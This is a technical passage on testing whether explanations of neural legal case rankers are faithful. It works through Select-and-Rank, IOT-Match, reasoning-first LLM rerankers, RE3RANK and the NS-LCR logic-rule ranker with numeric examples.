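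*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a different proof for features that carry overlapping information. Suppose two equally accurate copies of a ranker differ only in that one relies more on "window" and the other on "glass". An explanation that puts the two words in the same order for both copies is wrong about one of them. This is a serious objection to claims about a whole type of ranker, but a lawyer asking about the one ranker she uses doesn't need an answer that also holds for its copies.

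A related complaint is that explanation methods give importance to suppressor variables, which help a model only by cancelling noise. For example, if a court's standard header contains the word "theft", a ranker might count every "theft" and subtract those in the header. The header has no connection with relevance, but the ranker uses it to correct the count. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give importance to such variables, as do common deletion tests. Marking the header as important is a problem for someone who wants to learn what makes a case relevant, but it is correct for someone asking what the ranker used.

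### Narrow questions

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe a cycle in the field in which researchers propose explanation methods and others then refute them, with few methods proving consistently faithful. Supposedly faithful attributions often disagree, and their faithfulness varies with the task and the model. Probing classifiers for linguistic properties did as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. Madsen and colleagues add that without guarantees, nobody could recognise a faithful post hoc method if one appeared.

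This is a good reason to distrust a vendor who calls a method faithful in general, but a weaker objection to a specific claim about one ranker, which a tester can check. Madsen and colleagues themselves ask for a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness. They also accept that post hoc explanations could suit work such as drug discovery, where experiments then test the hypotheses that the explanations suggest.

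Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, the lawyer might ask whether case A would still rank above case B if the thief had taken something else. A tester could choose 20 other objects in advance, replace every mention of the navigation device with each one in turn, and rerun the ranking each time. If case B comes first in 17 of the 20 versions, changing the object usually reverses the order, even if an attribution method suggests otherwise. This result applies only to those objects and those two cases. Attributions are still useful for choosing which sentence to edit.

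### Choosing a test by its use

Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing a test based on what the explanation is about, what the rules require it to disclose, and what the disclosure is for. Their example is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, which gives the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the model's inputs.

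All three grounds help to choose the reference applicant. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should involve the standard for approval. One example in the official guidance uses applicants at or just above the passing score. The notice is also partly meant to help people improve or correct their applications, which favours a reference near that score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

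The grounds conflict when factors work together. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists two reasons would include only late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

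But measuring each factor's effect alone doesn't work in every case. If two problems can each trigger the same penalty, the notice would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open.

A law firm can choose a test on the same grounds. If the lawyer asks why case A ranks above case B, the test should measure the difference between their scores, not the difference between case A's score and an empty page's. The credit rules require the lender to give reasons it actually scored and to include every principal reason. A firm that adopted a similar rule for highlights would need to check that deleting any highlighted sentence affects the result and that no unhighlighted sentence has a larger effect than a highlighted one. If the lawyer is deciding whether to search again, replacing words with synonyms is more useful than either check.

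### A testing protocol

Before running any test, the tester should write down:

1. The claim in one sentence, including the ranker's version and whether the claim is about a score, a rank or a gap between two documents.
2. The queries and documents, with some from the top and some from further down the list, and some near-ties.
3. The unit of text, the rationale's length, and at least two ways of removing or replacing text.
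4. The number of edited copies for each explanation, how to combine the results, and what result would count against the claim.

If the tester uses some queries to choose a method or its settings, the final test needs different ones. It should also include these baselines:

- Random rationales of the same length, ideally 50 per document.
- A simple rationale, such as the sentences with the most query words. An expensive method should beat it.
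- An empty document, for tests that keep only the rationale.
- Edits that preserve the meaning, for tests that replace text.
- The same explanation method with new random samples. If the highlights change, it needs more copies.
- The same method applied to BM25, whose true word contributions are known.

The report should state whether higher or lower is better for each measure, and give both the average and the spread of results. It should show separate results for high and low ranks and for close and clear leads. If two tests disagree, the report should include both and state which claim each one tests.

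A useful result might then be that, in 140 of 200 theft queries, deleting the three highlighted sentences lowered the top case's score more than at least 49 of 50 random deletions did. Random highlights would do this in about eight queries. The lawyer could rely on that result for this version of the ranker and for similar queries, while remembering that the highlights failed this test in the other 60.

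## Using a ranker that selects or writes its reasons before it scores

A post hoc highlight needs testing because the ranker did not use it to compute the score. Some rankers instead select sentences or write out reasons first, then compute the score from that material. This makes some of the tests unnecessary, but only if no other text can affect the score.

### Selecting sentences before ranking

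Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand (2023), in *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking*, divide the work between two networks, a design they call Select-and-Rank. For the theft query, it would work like this:

1. A selector gives every sentence in case A a score for the query.
2. The system keeps the k sentences with the highest scores, in their original order, and discards the rest.
3. A BERT cross-encoder reads the query and the kept sentences, and outputs the relevance score.

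The kept sentences are the explanation. Training only needs labels for which of two documents is more relevant to a query, so nobody has to mark sentences. It adjusts both networks until the more relevant document scores at least 0.2 higher than the other.

Step 2 makes this training difficult. A sentence is either in or out, so the choice changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, and the ranker's errors cannot correct the selector. During training, Leonhardt and colleagues therefore use random sampling with a smooth approximation. If wᵢ is the selector's weight for sentence i and uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, the sentence gets the key

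$$\alpha_i^1=\log w_i-\log(-\log u_i)$$

The sentence with the largest key is then sentence i with a probability proportional to wᵢ, a result known as the Gumbel-max trick. To choose k sentences, the method makes k soft choices in a row, and after each one lowers the keys of the sentences it has largely chosen already:

$$p_i^j=\frac{\exp(\alpha_i^j/t)}{\sum_m \exp(\alpha_m^j/t)},\qquad \alpha_i^{j+1}=\alpha_i^j+\log(1-p_i^j),\qquad v_i=\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_i^j$$

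Suppose k is 2, the temperature t is 1, and three sentences have first-round probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the second round these become 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17. The totals vᵢ are 1.04, 0.69 and 0.27, so the first two sentences go to the ranker. The ranker receives their words unchanged, but the system calculates gradients as if it had multiplied each word vector by its sentence's weight, so an error in the final score can change the selector. After training, the system drops the randomness and keeps the top k.

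### The cost in ranking quality

Leonhardt and colleagues kept 20 sentences per document and tested the design on three collections: TREC-DL (43 web queries), Core17 (50 queries on news) and ClueWeb09 (200 web queries). These are the NDCG values for the top 20 results:

| What the BERT ranker reads | TREC-DL | Core17 | ClueWeb09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the document, up to 512 tokens | 0.581 | 0.419 | 0.313 |
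| 20 random sentences | 0.492 | 0.345 | 0.236 |
| 20 sentences chosen by BM25 | 0.568 | 0.412 | 0.297 |
| 20 sentences chosen by the trained selector | 0.597 | 0.411 | 0.303 |

The trained selector in the table is the simpler of two they built. It averages the word vectors in each sentence and compares the result with the query. It scored 0.016 higher than plain BERT on TREC-DL, which was not a significant difference, and 0.008 and 0.010 lower on the other two collections. It also performed about as well as plain BERT on most of 12 further datasets, many of them with short texts. Keeping only a few sentences made the explanation shorter but lowered ranking quality.

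BM25 did nearly as well as the trained selector at choosing sentences, scoring at most 0.029 lower, although its ranker had not been trained on selected sentences. A law firm might prefer BM25 because anyone can tell from the matching words why it chose a sentence.

### What the selection guarantees

The ranker does not receive discarded text. With the simpler selector, which scores each sentence from its own words and the query, deleting every discarded sentence from case A would leave the score unchanged, so the sufficiency gap is zero by construction.

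The guarantee is weaker with the other selector, a recurrent network that processes the whole document as one sequence. A discarded sentence can change the scores of its neighbours and thus which sentences the ranker receives. Court judgments can also exceed the system's length limits. Leonhardt and colleagues chose 20 sentences because 20 web or news sentences roughly fill BERT's 512 tokens. Legal sentences are often longer, so the system would cut off the last of the selected sentences but still highlight them. The selector also considered only the first 5,000 tokens of a document, and many judgments are longer.

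The design also does not explain why the selector chose these sentences. If the selector has learned to recognise irrelevant cases, it could send the ranker 20 sentences of boilerplate. The ranker would give the case a low score and the display would correctly show the boilerplate, but the selector would have determined the outcome.

The selection also does not explain how the ranker used the sentences it received. Leonhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the ranker may rely on only some of them. If 20 of a judgment's 30 sentences are selected, the lawyer would still need deletion tests or attributions within those 20 to find which ones affected the score.

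Three of their experiments bear on faithfulness, though one of them less than its title suggests:

- **Removing top sentences.** On TREC-DL, removing the sentences that the selector scored highest lowered NDCG more than removing the same number of random ones from the 20. This suggests that the selector's scores partly reflect what the ranker relies on. But a ranking can change without its NDCG falling, so the change in the ranker's scores would be a more direct measure.
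- **A planted clue.** They added one extra sentence to every relevant document, in both the training and the test data. The system learned to rely on it and put a relevant document first for every test query. In all but a few cases, the selector gave the planted sentence its highest score. This is good evidence, because the correct explanation was known in advance.
- **A user study of "faithfulness".** Eighty people judged whether documents were relevant from 5, 10 or 15 selected sentences or from the full text. They were about equally accurate in each condition, and faster with fewer sentences. This shows that the selections are useful summaries, but it does not test what the ranker used.

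The selections can also explain errors. For the query "how long to hold bow in yoga", one version of the system ranked a page about hunting bows fifth, and the top sentence it selected from the page was about pulling back a bow before releasing the arrow. For a claim about naval ranks, the selector missed the only sentence in an article that showed whether the claim was true, and the article was ranked 23rd. A post hoc highlight could not have established that the ranker never received that sentence.

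These explanations apply only to the new ranker. On TREC-DL, more than 90% of the query-document pairs had some selected text beyond plain BERT's input limit, yet both rankers did about equally well. Leonhardt and colleagues infer that documents repeat their relevant information. They also suggest explaining plain BERT by limiting the selector to the first 20 sentences, which gives similar ranking quality. But similar NDCG doesn't show that the selected sentences account for plain BERT's scores, so a firm that wants explanations of its present ranker would still have to test them on that ranker.

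### Labelling sentences by their legal role

Select-and-Rank does not distinguish between a fact, an element of the offence and a point in dispute. IOT-Match, the method that Yu and colleagues built for legal cases, does. It compares two cases and classifies them as matched, partially matched or mismatched:

1. A version of BERT trained on Chinese legal cases turns each sentence into a vector.
2. A classifier labels each sentence as a key circumstance, a constitutive element of the crime, a focus of dispute, or none of these. The system discards the last group.
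3. An alignment step pairs sentences across the two cases. Aligned sentences are reasons for a match and the others are reasons against it.
4. Three text generators each write an explanation from the labelled sentences, one arguing for each possible verdict.
5. A final network reads the remaining sentences and all three explanations, and chooses the verdict. The system displays the explanation written for that verdict.

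### Optimal transport with two sentences per case

The alignment step uses optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here the places are sentences. The M sentences in one case each send out 1/M, and the N sentences in the other each receive 1/N. If cₘₙ is the cost of pairing sentences m and n, the method looks for the amounts aₘₙ that minimise

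$$\sum_{m,n}a_{mn}c_{mn}+\gamma\sum_{m,n}a_{mn}\log a_{mn}$$

The second term spreads the amounts out and makes the calculation fast. Each cost is the distance in meaning between two sentences, reduced if they have the same legal label.

Suppose the lawyer's query and case A have two sentences each, with these invented distances:

| Query | Case A: broke a van's window | Case A: took a navigation device |
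|---|---|---|
| Smashed a car's window | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Took a dashcam from the car | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Each sentence has a weight of 0.5. The dashcam sentence is closer to the van's window (0.4) than to the navigation device (0.5), but the query's window sentence is much closer to the van's window (0.2) than to the device (0.8). Pairing window with window and dashcam with device gives a total weighted distance of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, while the opposite pairing gives 0.60. Optimal transport minimizes this total, so it aligns the dashcam with the navigation device. Finding each sentence's nearest partner separately would align the dashcam with the van's window instead.

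With γ set to 0.25, the plan puts 0.37 on each of the two correct pairs and 0.13 on each of the others. If the classifier labels the window sentences as key circumstances and the device sentences as elements of the crime, with a discount of 0.3 for equal labels, each correct pair gets 0.45. The system treats a pair as aligned if its amount reaches a threshold.

Aligned sentences may not closely resemble each other, because every sentence must send its full amount somewhere. If the thief in case A had taken an umbrella and the distance to the dashcam sentence were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the amount on that pair would still be 0.40, mainly because both sentences have the same label. The alignment may be legally right, since both sentences describe the taking of property, but a reader could easily think it means the two objects are alike.

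The "IOT" in IOT-Match stands for "inverse" optimal transport, which describes how the network is trained. Ordinary optimal transport finds the best plan for known costs, whereas Yu and colleagues train the network to produce costs whose best plan reproduces alignments marked by legal experts. These alignments are sparse. In the pair of forged-identity-card cases described earlier, the annotators aligned only two of 128 possible sentence pairs. Requiring every sentence to send out a fixed amount helps keep the network from overfitting such sparse labels, and IOT-Match stayed competitive with only 10% to 20% of the labels.

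### ELAM and agreement with legal experts

Yu and colleagues created the ELAM dataset (Explainable Legal cAse Matching) for this task. They collected 8,955 Chinese cases on crimes of obstructing public order, sampled query cases from them, and formed 5,000 pairs, holding out 500 for validation and 500 for testing. Legal experts labelled every sentence, aligned sentences across the two cases, chose one of the three verdicts, and explained it in their own words. An average case has about 16 sentences, and the experts marked about 12 of them as rationales.

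Yu and colleagues also adapted an existing dataset on private lending, which they call eCAIL. Its cases average 124 sentences, of which 12 have tags that serve as rationales. They derived the verdict for each pair of cases from the number of tags the two share, without expert judgment, and used the tags themselves as the explanation.

IOT-Match chose the right verdict for 73.87% of ELAM pairs and 82.00% of eCAIL pairs, compared with 71.86% and 73.33% for the best competitors. Its rationales agreed with the labels 86.82% of the time on ELAM and 96.26% on eCAIL, compared with 83.09% and 95.30% for the best earlier methods. The eCAIL figure is less impressive if it counts individual sentences, because a system that marked no sentences would then be right about 90% of the time. Two annotators compared 50 generated explanations from each dataset with the reference explanations, and the published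 counts for "same meaning" are 46 for ELAM and 44 for eCAIL.

All of these rationale and explanation scores measure plausibility, not what the final network used to reach its verdict.

### What the matcher used

To test faithfulness, Yu and colleagues gave the final network different inputs and measured the accuracy of its verdicts:

| Input | ELAM | eCAIL |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 68.83% | 71.33% |
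| Rationale sentences only | 70.35% | 72.67% |
| All sentences except the rationales | 65.01% | 72.40% |
| Explanations only | 71.27% | 68.47% |
| All sentences and explanations | 73.65% | 71.33% |
| All except the rationales, and explanations | 69.98% | 79.20% |
| Rationale sentences and explanations | 73.87% | 82.00% |

They conclude that accuracy drops dramatically without the rationales. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.82 points on ELAM, a modest drop given that the rationales make up about three-quarters of a case. On eCAIL, removing them raised accuracy by 1.07 points, and the remaining sentences alone gave almost the same accuracy as the rationales alone. The test has no control with random sentences, and because it measures accuracy, it would not detect verdicts that changed from one wrong answer to another.

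Some rows of the table need checking because they contain identical results. On eCAIL, the results for all sentences with explanations match those for all sentences alone on all four published measures. On both datasets, the results for all sentences alone also match those of Sentence-BERT, a separate competitor. If a new network was trained for each input, the figures show how much information each input contains, as with ROAR; otherwise, they may partly reflect the network's unfamiliarity with the input.

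The explanations seem to help. On ELAM, adding them to the rationales raised accuracy from 70.35% to 73.87%. But the generators write them from the rationale sentences, so the "all except the rationales, and explanations" setting still contains rationale information. On eCAIL, the generators learned to write the tags that the verdict labels were derived from, so the large gain there may result from how the dataset was built.

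The final network might also respond to an explanation's form rather than its argument. Yu and colleagues point out that explanations for the same verdict tend to have the same form, which a network could use as a shortcut, and they added a training penalty to discourage this. The verdict also depends on all three explanations, including two that the reader never sees. A weak argument for "mismatched" could have decided the verdict, but the display would show only the argument for "matched".

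### Rankers that write before they rank

Large language models can write their reasons in free text. In *ReasonRank*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to read a query and 20 passages, write their reasoning, and then rank the passages. For the training data, a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, selected relevant passages and wrote the example reasoning and rankings. After filtering, 13,000 examples remained.

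The models first learned to imitate these examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded good rankings:

$$R=\text{NDCG@10}+\phi\cdot\text{Recall@10}+\gamma\cdot\text{RBO}$$

Recall@10 is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top ten, and RBO (rank-biased overlap) measures similarity to DeepSeek-R1's ranking. An output in the wrong format gets a reward of 0 or −1 instead. No term depends on the content of the reasoning, so two correctly formatted outputs with the same list get the same reward, even if the reasoning supports the list in one and contradicts it in the other. The first training stage teaches the model to write reasons that resemble DeepSeek-R1's, which makes them plausible whether or not the model uses them.

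ReasonRank ranks 100 passages in nine rounds, writing separate reasoning for each. It ranks 20 passages at a time, starting from the bottom of the list and moving up ten places after each round. A passage that starts near the bottom and finishes first goes through all nine rounds. If case A had taken that route, the reasoning from the final round would explain only why it beat the 19 other cases in that round.

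### Testing whether the written reasoning matters

A ranker that writes its reasons can still read the query and documents when it gives its answer so, unlike the sentences Select-and-Rank discards, any of that text can affect the score directly. A tester can check whether the reasoning also affects the score by keeping the query and documents the same, editing the reasoning, and having the model continue from the edited version to its answer.

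The example below uses a ranker that scores one case at a time and takes its probability of answering "relevant" as the score. The scores for case A are invented:

| Reasoning placed before the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 |
| A second version that the model wrote for the same case | 0.88 |
| None | 0.84 |
| First half only | 0.89 |
| Reasoning about another case that the model also found relevant | 0.86 |
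| Original, with "navigation device" changed to "umbrella" | 0.89 |
| Original, with the conclusion changed to "not relevant" | 0.20 |

The second row is the control. Models usually write something slightly different each time, so a change of 0.02 means little. Removing the reasoning lowers the score by 0.06, but part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since a model trained to reason first has rarely answered without reasoning. Substituting reasoning from another case keeps the familiar format, and the score is almost as high as with the original reasoning. Changing the conclusion is the only edit that has a large effect.

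For a model like ReasonRank, which outputs a list, the tester can compute Kendall's tau between the original list and the new one, and compare it with the tau between two ordinary runs as a control.

### Whether reasoning improves the ranking

ReasonRank's two sizes beat the previous best systems by 3 and 5 points on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that need reasoning to answer. But the systems also differ in their training data and models, so we can't attribute the gain to the written reasoning. The same problem affects a comparison in which ReasonRank scored lower. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) reranked Wikipedia articles with several systems of similar size. With BM25 as the first stage and rewritten queries, ReasonRank reached an NDCG of 0.712, and RankZephyr, which writes no reasoning, reached 0.760.

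Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Polarization*. They trained the same language models to score one passage at a time, either by answering "true" or "false" directly or by writing reasoning first. Direct scoring did better in 41 of 42 comparisons across seven Qwen models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), two sources of example reasoning, and three benchmarks (BRIGHT and the 2019 and 2020 editions of TREC-DL). Without this training, results were mixed, and reasoning helped some of the smaller models.

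They then tried to repair the reasoning models in three ways. These are the NDCG results, multiplied by 100, for two of the repairs on the model with eight billion parameters:

| Version | TREC-DL 2019 | TREC-DL 2020 | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 71.2 | 69.1 | 23.5 |
| Reasoning first | 66.4 | 62.0 | 19.8 |
| Reasoning first, with rewards for correct answers | 70.3 | 66.9 | 20.8 |
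| Reasoning first, then a separate scoring model | 67.4 | 61.2 | 21.7 |

The rewards made the reasoning models about as accurate as the direct ones at classifying passages, but the reasoning models still ranked worse because ranking also depends on differences in confidence. If two relevant passages have direct scores of 0.97 and 0.91, and reasoning raises both to 0.99, both are still classified correctly but their order is lost. The third repair, training on relevance grades from 0 to 4, improved both kinds of model, but direct scoring still led by 2.0 to 11.3 points on the two TREC-DL sets.

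Chen and colleagues suggest that text is too coarse to carry fine differences in relevance. This may be part of the explanation, but the model still has the query and passage when it answers, so the relevance information doesn't have to pass through the reasoning text. Even the separate scoring model received the query and passage along with the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model to give its answer twice, once before the reasoning and once after. The two answers always agreed, but ranking passages by the model's confidence in the first answer gave an NDCG of 72.7 on TREC-DL 2019, while ranking by its confidence in the second gave 68.2. They attribute the drop to the reasoning in between. The model may instead have learned to copy its first answer, which would make it almost equally confident in every second answer, whatever the reasoning contained. Replacing the reasoning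 with unrelated text of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Reading relevance through the reasoning tokens

A ranker can also use the reasoning without relying on the answer written at the end. In the system that Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *RE3RANK*, describe, one model reads a question and 50 candidate passages and writes its reasoning. A second model reads all of this, and the system takes the scores from two of its attention heads. A candidate's score is the attention that the reasoning tokens give to it:

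$$r_i=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\in c_i}A^{h}_{t,j}$$

Here H is the set of two heads, T is the number of reasoning tokens, and A is the attention weight from reasoning token t to token j of candidate cᵢ. For example, with one head and two reasoning tokens, if the first token gives 0.30 of its attention to case A and 0.12 to case B, and the second gives 0.10 and 0.20, then case A scores 0.20 and case B scores 0.16.

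This system computes each score by averaging attention weights, so the score can be divided exactly among pairs of reasoning words and passage words. In the example, case A leads because of the first token, although the second favours case B. Attention weights are usually a poor explanation because later layers may not use them, but no layers come after them here. The breakdown is therefore faithful by construction, though it does not explain why the heads assigned those weights.

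Yan and colleagues compared this method with one that uses attention from the question's tokens. Across nine benchmarks of questions about encyclopedia articles, novels and long conversations, models with four billion parameters averaged an NDCG of 82.23 with the reasoning and 80.33 with the question. Before training, they averaged 77.52 and 76.12. The reasoning therefore seems to help, although the system that uses it also has a second model and uses one different attention head. They also report that shortening the reasoning makes the system faster but less accurate, which suggests that the later parts contribute to its accuracy.

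These results do not conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, because the two studies obtained their scores differently. Chen and colleagues scored passages one at a time and took the score from the answer token, while Yan and colleagues had the model compare 50 candidates and took continuous values from its attention.

The gain does not show that the reasoning is correct or that it means what it appears to mean. The vectors at the reasoning tokens also carry information from the question and the passages, so a string of filler words might produce some of the same scores. Training the second model alone improved recall in the top three by 4.62 points, and also training the model that writes the reasoning added only 0.35. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking objective does not guarantee readable text and that they have not checked whether the reasoning is correct.

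### Whether the stated reasons are the operative ones

In the invented test above, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.20 when the conclusion changed, so it depended on the text. But the score hardly changed when the text described an umbrella instead of a navigation device. The lawyer would therefore be wrong to conclude that case A ranked first because the thief took a similar device, even if the model had written that.

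A stricter test changes the same fact separately in the judgment and in the reasoning. Suppose a ranker gives case A these scores:

| | Reasoning mentions a navigation device | Reasoning mentions an umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment mentions a navigation device | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Judgment mentions an umbrella | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Changing the stolen object in the judgment lowers the score by 0.16, while changing it in the written reasoning lowers the score by 0.02. The reasoning therefore names a fact that affects the score, but the ranker takes that fact almost entirely from the judgment. If the drops were reversed, the ranker would be using its written reasoning. The same test could show whether the sentencing models that Kang and colleagues trained use theirs.

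In two of the four versions, the judgment contradicts the reasoning. This rarely happens in ordinary use, and the contradiction itself may lower the score. The tester can again use a paraphrase such as "satnav" as a control, this time in the reasoning.

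## Using logic rules to rank and explain legal cases

A model that writes out its reasons can score a case without using them. A neuro-symbolic ranker makes this harder by combining neural scores with explicit logic rules, so a reader can recompute at least part of its score from a formula. The rules consist of predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a case, such as "the defendant stole private property".

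Lawyers already compare cases partly by rule. According to *How Vital is the Jurisprudential Relevance* (2025), official guidance in China gives three criteria for a relevant case: the applicable law, the central point of dispute and the essential facts. In one of the paper's examples, a candidate case matches the query because the same article of the criminal code applies to both, even though much of the story differs.

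### From statute to ranked list

NS-LCR is a ranker of this kind for Chinese criminal cases, built by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Logic Rules as Explanations for Legal Case Retrieval*. It covers the applicable law and the facts, but has no separate step for the point of dispute. It adds two rule-based rankings to an existing neural ranker:

1. Annotators rewrite each article of the criminal law as predicates connected by "and", "or" and "not". Three postgraduates in artificial intelligence with legal training did this for 441 articles, and professionals checked the results.
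2. For each candidate case, the system looks up the articles that the court applied. Simple text processing is enough, because the judgments name them.
3. A BERT model trained on criminal judgments reads one predicate together with the query and outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how well the query satisfies it.
4. Fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, combines these scores into a law-level score for the candidate.
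5. A second module pairs each sentence in the query with the most similar sentences in the candidate, and combines the similarities into a case-level score.
6. The system ranks the candidates three times, by neural score, law-level score and case-level score, and merges the three rankings.

The explanation consists of the predicates with their scores and the sentence pairs with their similarities.

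The training data for step 3 had no human labels showing whether a set of facts satisfied a predicate. Sun and colleagues used fact descriptions from past judgments as training queries and used BM25 to choose which predicates to count as satisfied. They used other predicates, from the same chapter of the code and from different chapters, as negative examples. The model may therefore have learned which predicates share vocabulary with a description. It could give "steals a relatively large amount of private property" a high score because the description contains words about stealing, even if the amount was small.

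### Article 264 in fuzzy logic

The main example is a dashcam theft much like the lawyer's. In the query, two defendants took a dashcam worth RMB 2,587 from a car. In the candidate case, a man pried open a vehicle's window and stole a phone and more than RMB 1,600. The court applied Article 264, on theft, which the example shortens to three predicates. They get these scores for the query:

- Steals a relatively large amount of private property: 0.8
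- Steals a relatively large amount of public property: 0.2
- Commits theft repeatedly: 0.05

Any one of them is enough for theft, so the rule joins them by "or". NS-LCR uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which n statements with scores s₁ to sₙ combine as follows:

$$\text{or}=\min\Big(1,\sum_i s_i\Big),\qquad \text{and}=\max\Big(0,\sum_i s_i-(n-1)\Big)$$

The three scores add up to 1.05, so the "or" gives 1, and the query counts as fully satisfying Article 264 although no single predicate scored above 0.8. "And" is just as severe in the other direction. If an offence has five required elements and the query satisfies each at 0.8, the result is 4 − 4 = 0, the same as for a query that satisfies none of them. Other common versions of fuzzy logic give very different results for the same scores:

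| Version | 0.8 or 0.2 or 0.05 | Five elements at 0.8, joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0 |
| Largest value for "or", smallest for "and" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Products | 0.85 | 0.33 |

A reader who sees only the rule and the predicate scores cannot tell which version the system used. The scores also don't show how much each predicate matters. Setting the first score to zero would lower the law-level result from 1 to 0.25, while doing the same to the second would lower it to 0.85, and doing so to the third would change nothing.

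### Where the printed rule and the computation differ

The law-level explanation uses "or" to join the articles that the court applied, but Sun and colleagues compute the score by averaging over the articles. This difference can matter a lot because a candidate in their data cites about six articles on average.

Suppose case A had come from a Chinese court. Its thief confessed, so the court might have applied an article on confession as well as Article 264, while the court in case B applied only Article 264. The lawyer's client has not confessed. If the query scores 1 on theft and 0 on confession, the printed "or" gives both cases 1, but the average gives case B 1 and case A 0.5. Case A then falls in the law ranking because of an article that has little to do with how it resembles the query. The explanation would show the low confession score, but a reader who took the "or" literally would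 assume that this score did not affect case A's rank.

If both courts had applied only Article 264, the two cases would have the same law-level score, because that score depends only on the query and the list of articles. The BERT model in step 3 does not receive the candidate's facts. The rule can therefore explain why theft cases rank above fraud cases, but usually not why one theft case ranks above another.

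The case-level explanation has a similar mismatch. It joins sentence pairs by "and", but the score is their geometric mean:

$$r_C=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here m is the number of pairs and cᵢ is the similarity of the two sentences in pair i. It is computed from the sentences' vectors, which come from Sentence-BERT, an off-the-shelf model. In the example, the sentences about riding to the scene and prying open the window have a similarity of 0.1, and the two sentences about the stolen goods have a similarity of 0.9. The geometric mean is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. Łukasiewicz "and" would give 0.1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.

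The geometric mean is probably a better choice for ranking than Łukasiewicz "and". A query in LeCaRD, one of the two test collections, has about seven sentences, so three matches per sentence give about 21 pairs. Łukasiewicz "and" would give zero for 21 pairs even if each had a similarity of 0.8. Sun and colleagues chose the geometric mean because one dissimilar pair should make the whole score low, but it doesn't behave like "and" over this many pairs either. If 20 pairs have a similarity of 0.8 and one has 0.1, the score is still 0.72.

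The system also drops pairs with a similarity of zero or less, so a worse match can raise the case-level score. If the first pair in the example had scored −0.05 instead of 0.1, the system would have dropped it from the rule and the case-level score would have risen to at least 0.9. This should be rare, because the module looks for the closest matches.

### Merging three rankings

The last step uses reciprocal rank fusion, which combines rankings without comparing their scores. A candidate's final score is

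$$r=\sum_{i}\frac{w_i}{60+\text{rank}_i}$$

where i runs over the neural, law-level and case-level rankings, and wᵢ is the weight of each. Suppose all the weights are 1. Case C is tenth in the neural ranking and second in the other two, and case D is first in the neural ranking and 20th in the other two:

$$\text{C}:\ \tfrac{1}{70}+\tfrac{1}{62}+\tfrac{1}{62}=0.0465,\qquad \text{D}:\ \tfrac{1}{61}+\tfrac{1}{80}+\tfrac{1}{80}=0.0414$$

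Case C ranks above case D because of the rules. Its lead of 0.0052 divides exactly into −0.0021 from the neural ranking and +0.0036 from each of the other rankings, and this breakdown would be a faithful explanation of the order.

Sun and colleagues, however, want the neural ranker to dominate near the top of the list, where they expect it to be most reliable, and the rules to count for more further down. The neural ranking always has a weight of 1, and each rule-based ranking has a weight of sin(x·π/2), where x depends on the case's rank in that ranking and on a setting γ. If x is the rank as a fraction of a list of 100, the rule-based ranking has a weight of 0.03 for a case in second place and 0.31 for one in 20th place.

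The printed definition has a strange consequence. The law ranking would add 0.0005 to the score of a case in second place and 0.0039 to the score of a case in 20th place, so moving up in the law ranking could push a case down the final list. Basing the weight on the neural rank would fit the stated purpose better. The three possibilities do not agree on which case wins:

| Weights of the rule-based rankings | Case C | Case D |
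|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.0465 | 0.0414 |
| From the rank in the same rule-based ranking | 0.0153 | 0.0241 |
| From the neural rank | 0.0193 | 0.0168 |

The setting γ is also unclear. Sun and colleagues tried 0, 1, 2 and 50, and state that 0 gives all three rankings equal weight. If x were the rank divided by γ, γ could not be 0, and with γ at 1, the first four places would have weights of 1, 0, −1 and 0. If x were the fractional rank raised to the power γ, 0 would give equal weights, and 50 would give the rules almost no weight except at the bottom of the list. They do not report which value produced their results. Anyone relying on the explanations should check their public code to see how it scales the ranks, which rank determines the weight, and which γ it uses.

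### What is faithful by construction

Sun and colleagues describe NS-LCR as having "built-in faithful explainability". That holds for some parts of the system:

| Part | Faithful by construction? |
|---|---|
| Law-level score, given the predicate scores | Yes, if the display also shows that the system averages over articles |
| Case-level score, given the similarities | Yes, if the display shows a geometric mean instead of "and" |
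| Why a predicate scored 0.8 | No, since a BERT model produced the score |
| Why two sentences have a similarity of 0.9 | No, for the same reason |
| The neural ranker's score | No, and the explanation leaves it out |
| Final position | Only if the display adds all three ranks and their weights |

The missing neural ranking matters most to the lawyer. If case A ranks first because of the neural ranking, the rule about Article 264 may accurately explain a score that had no influence on the order. If the weights are close to zero, this could be true of nearly the whole list. Adding three ranks and three weights to the display would fix this with almost no extra work. The neural ranker itself would still need one of the post hoc methods, with the usual tests.

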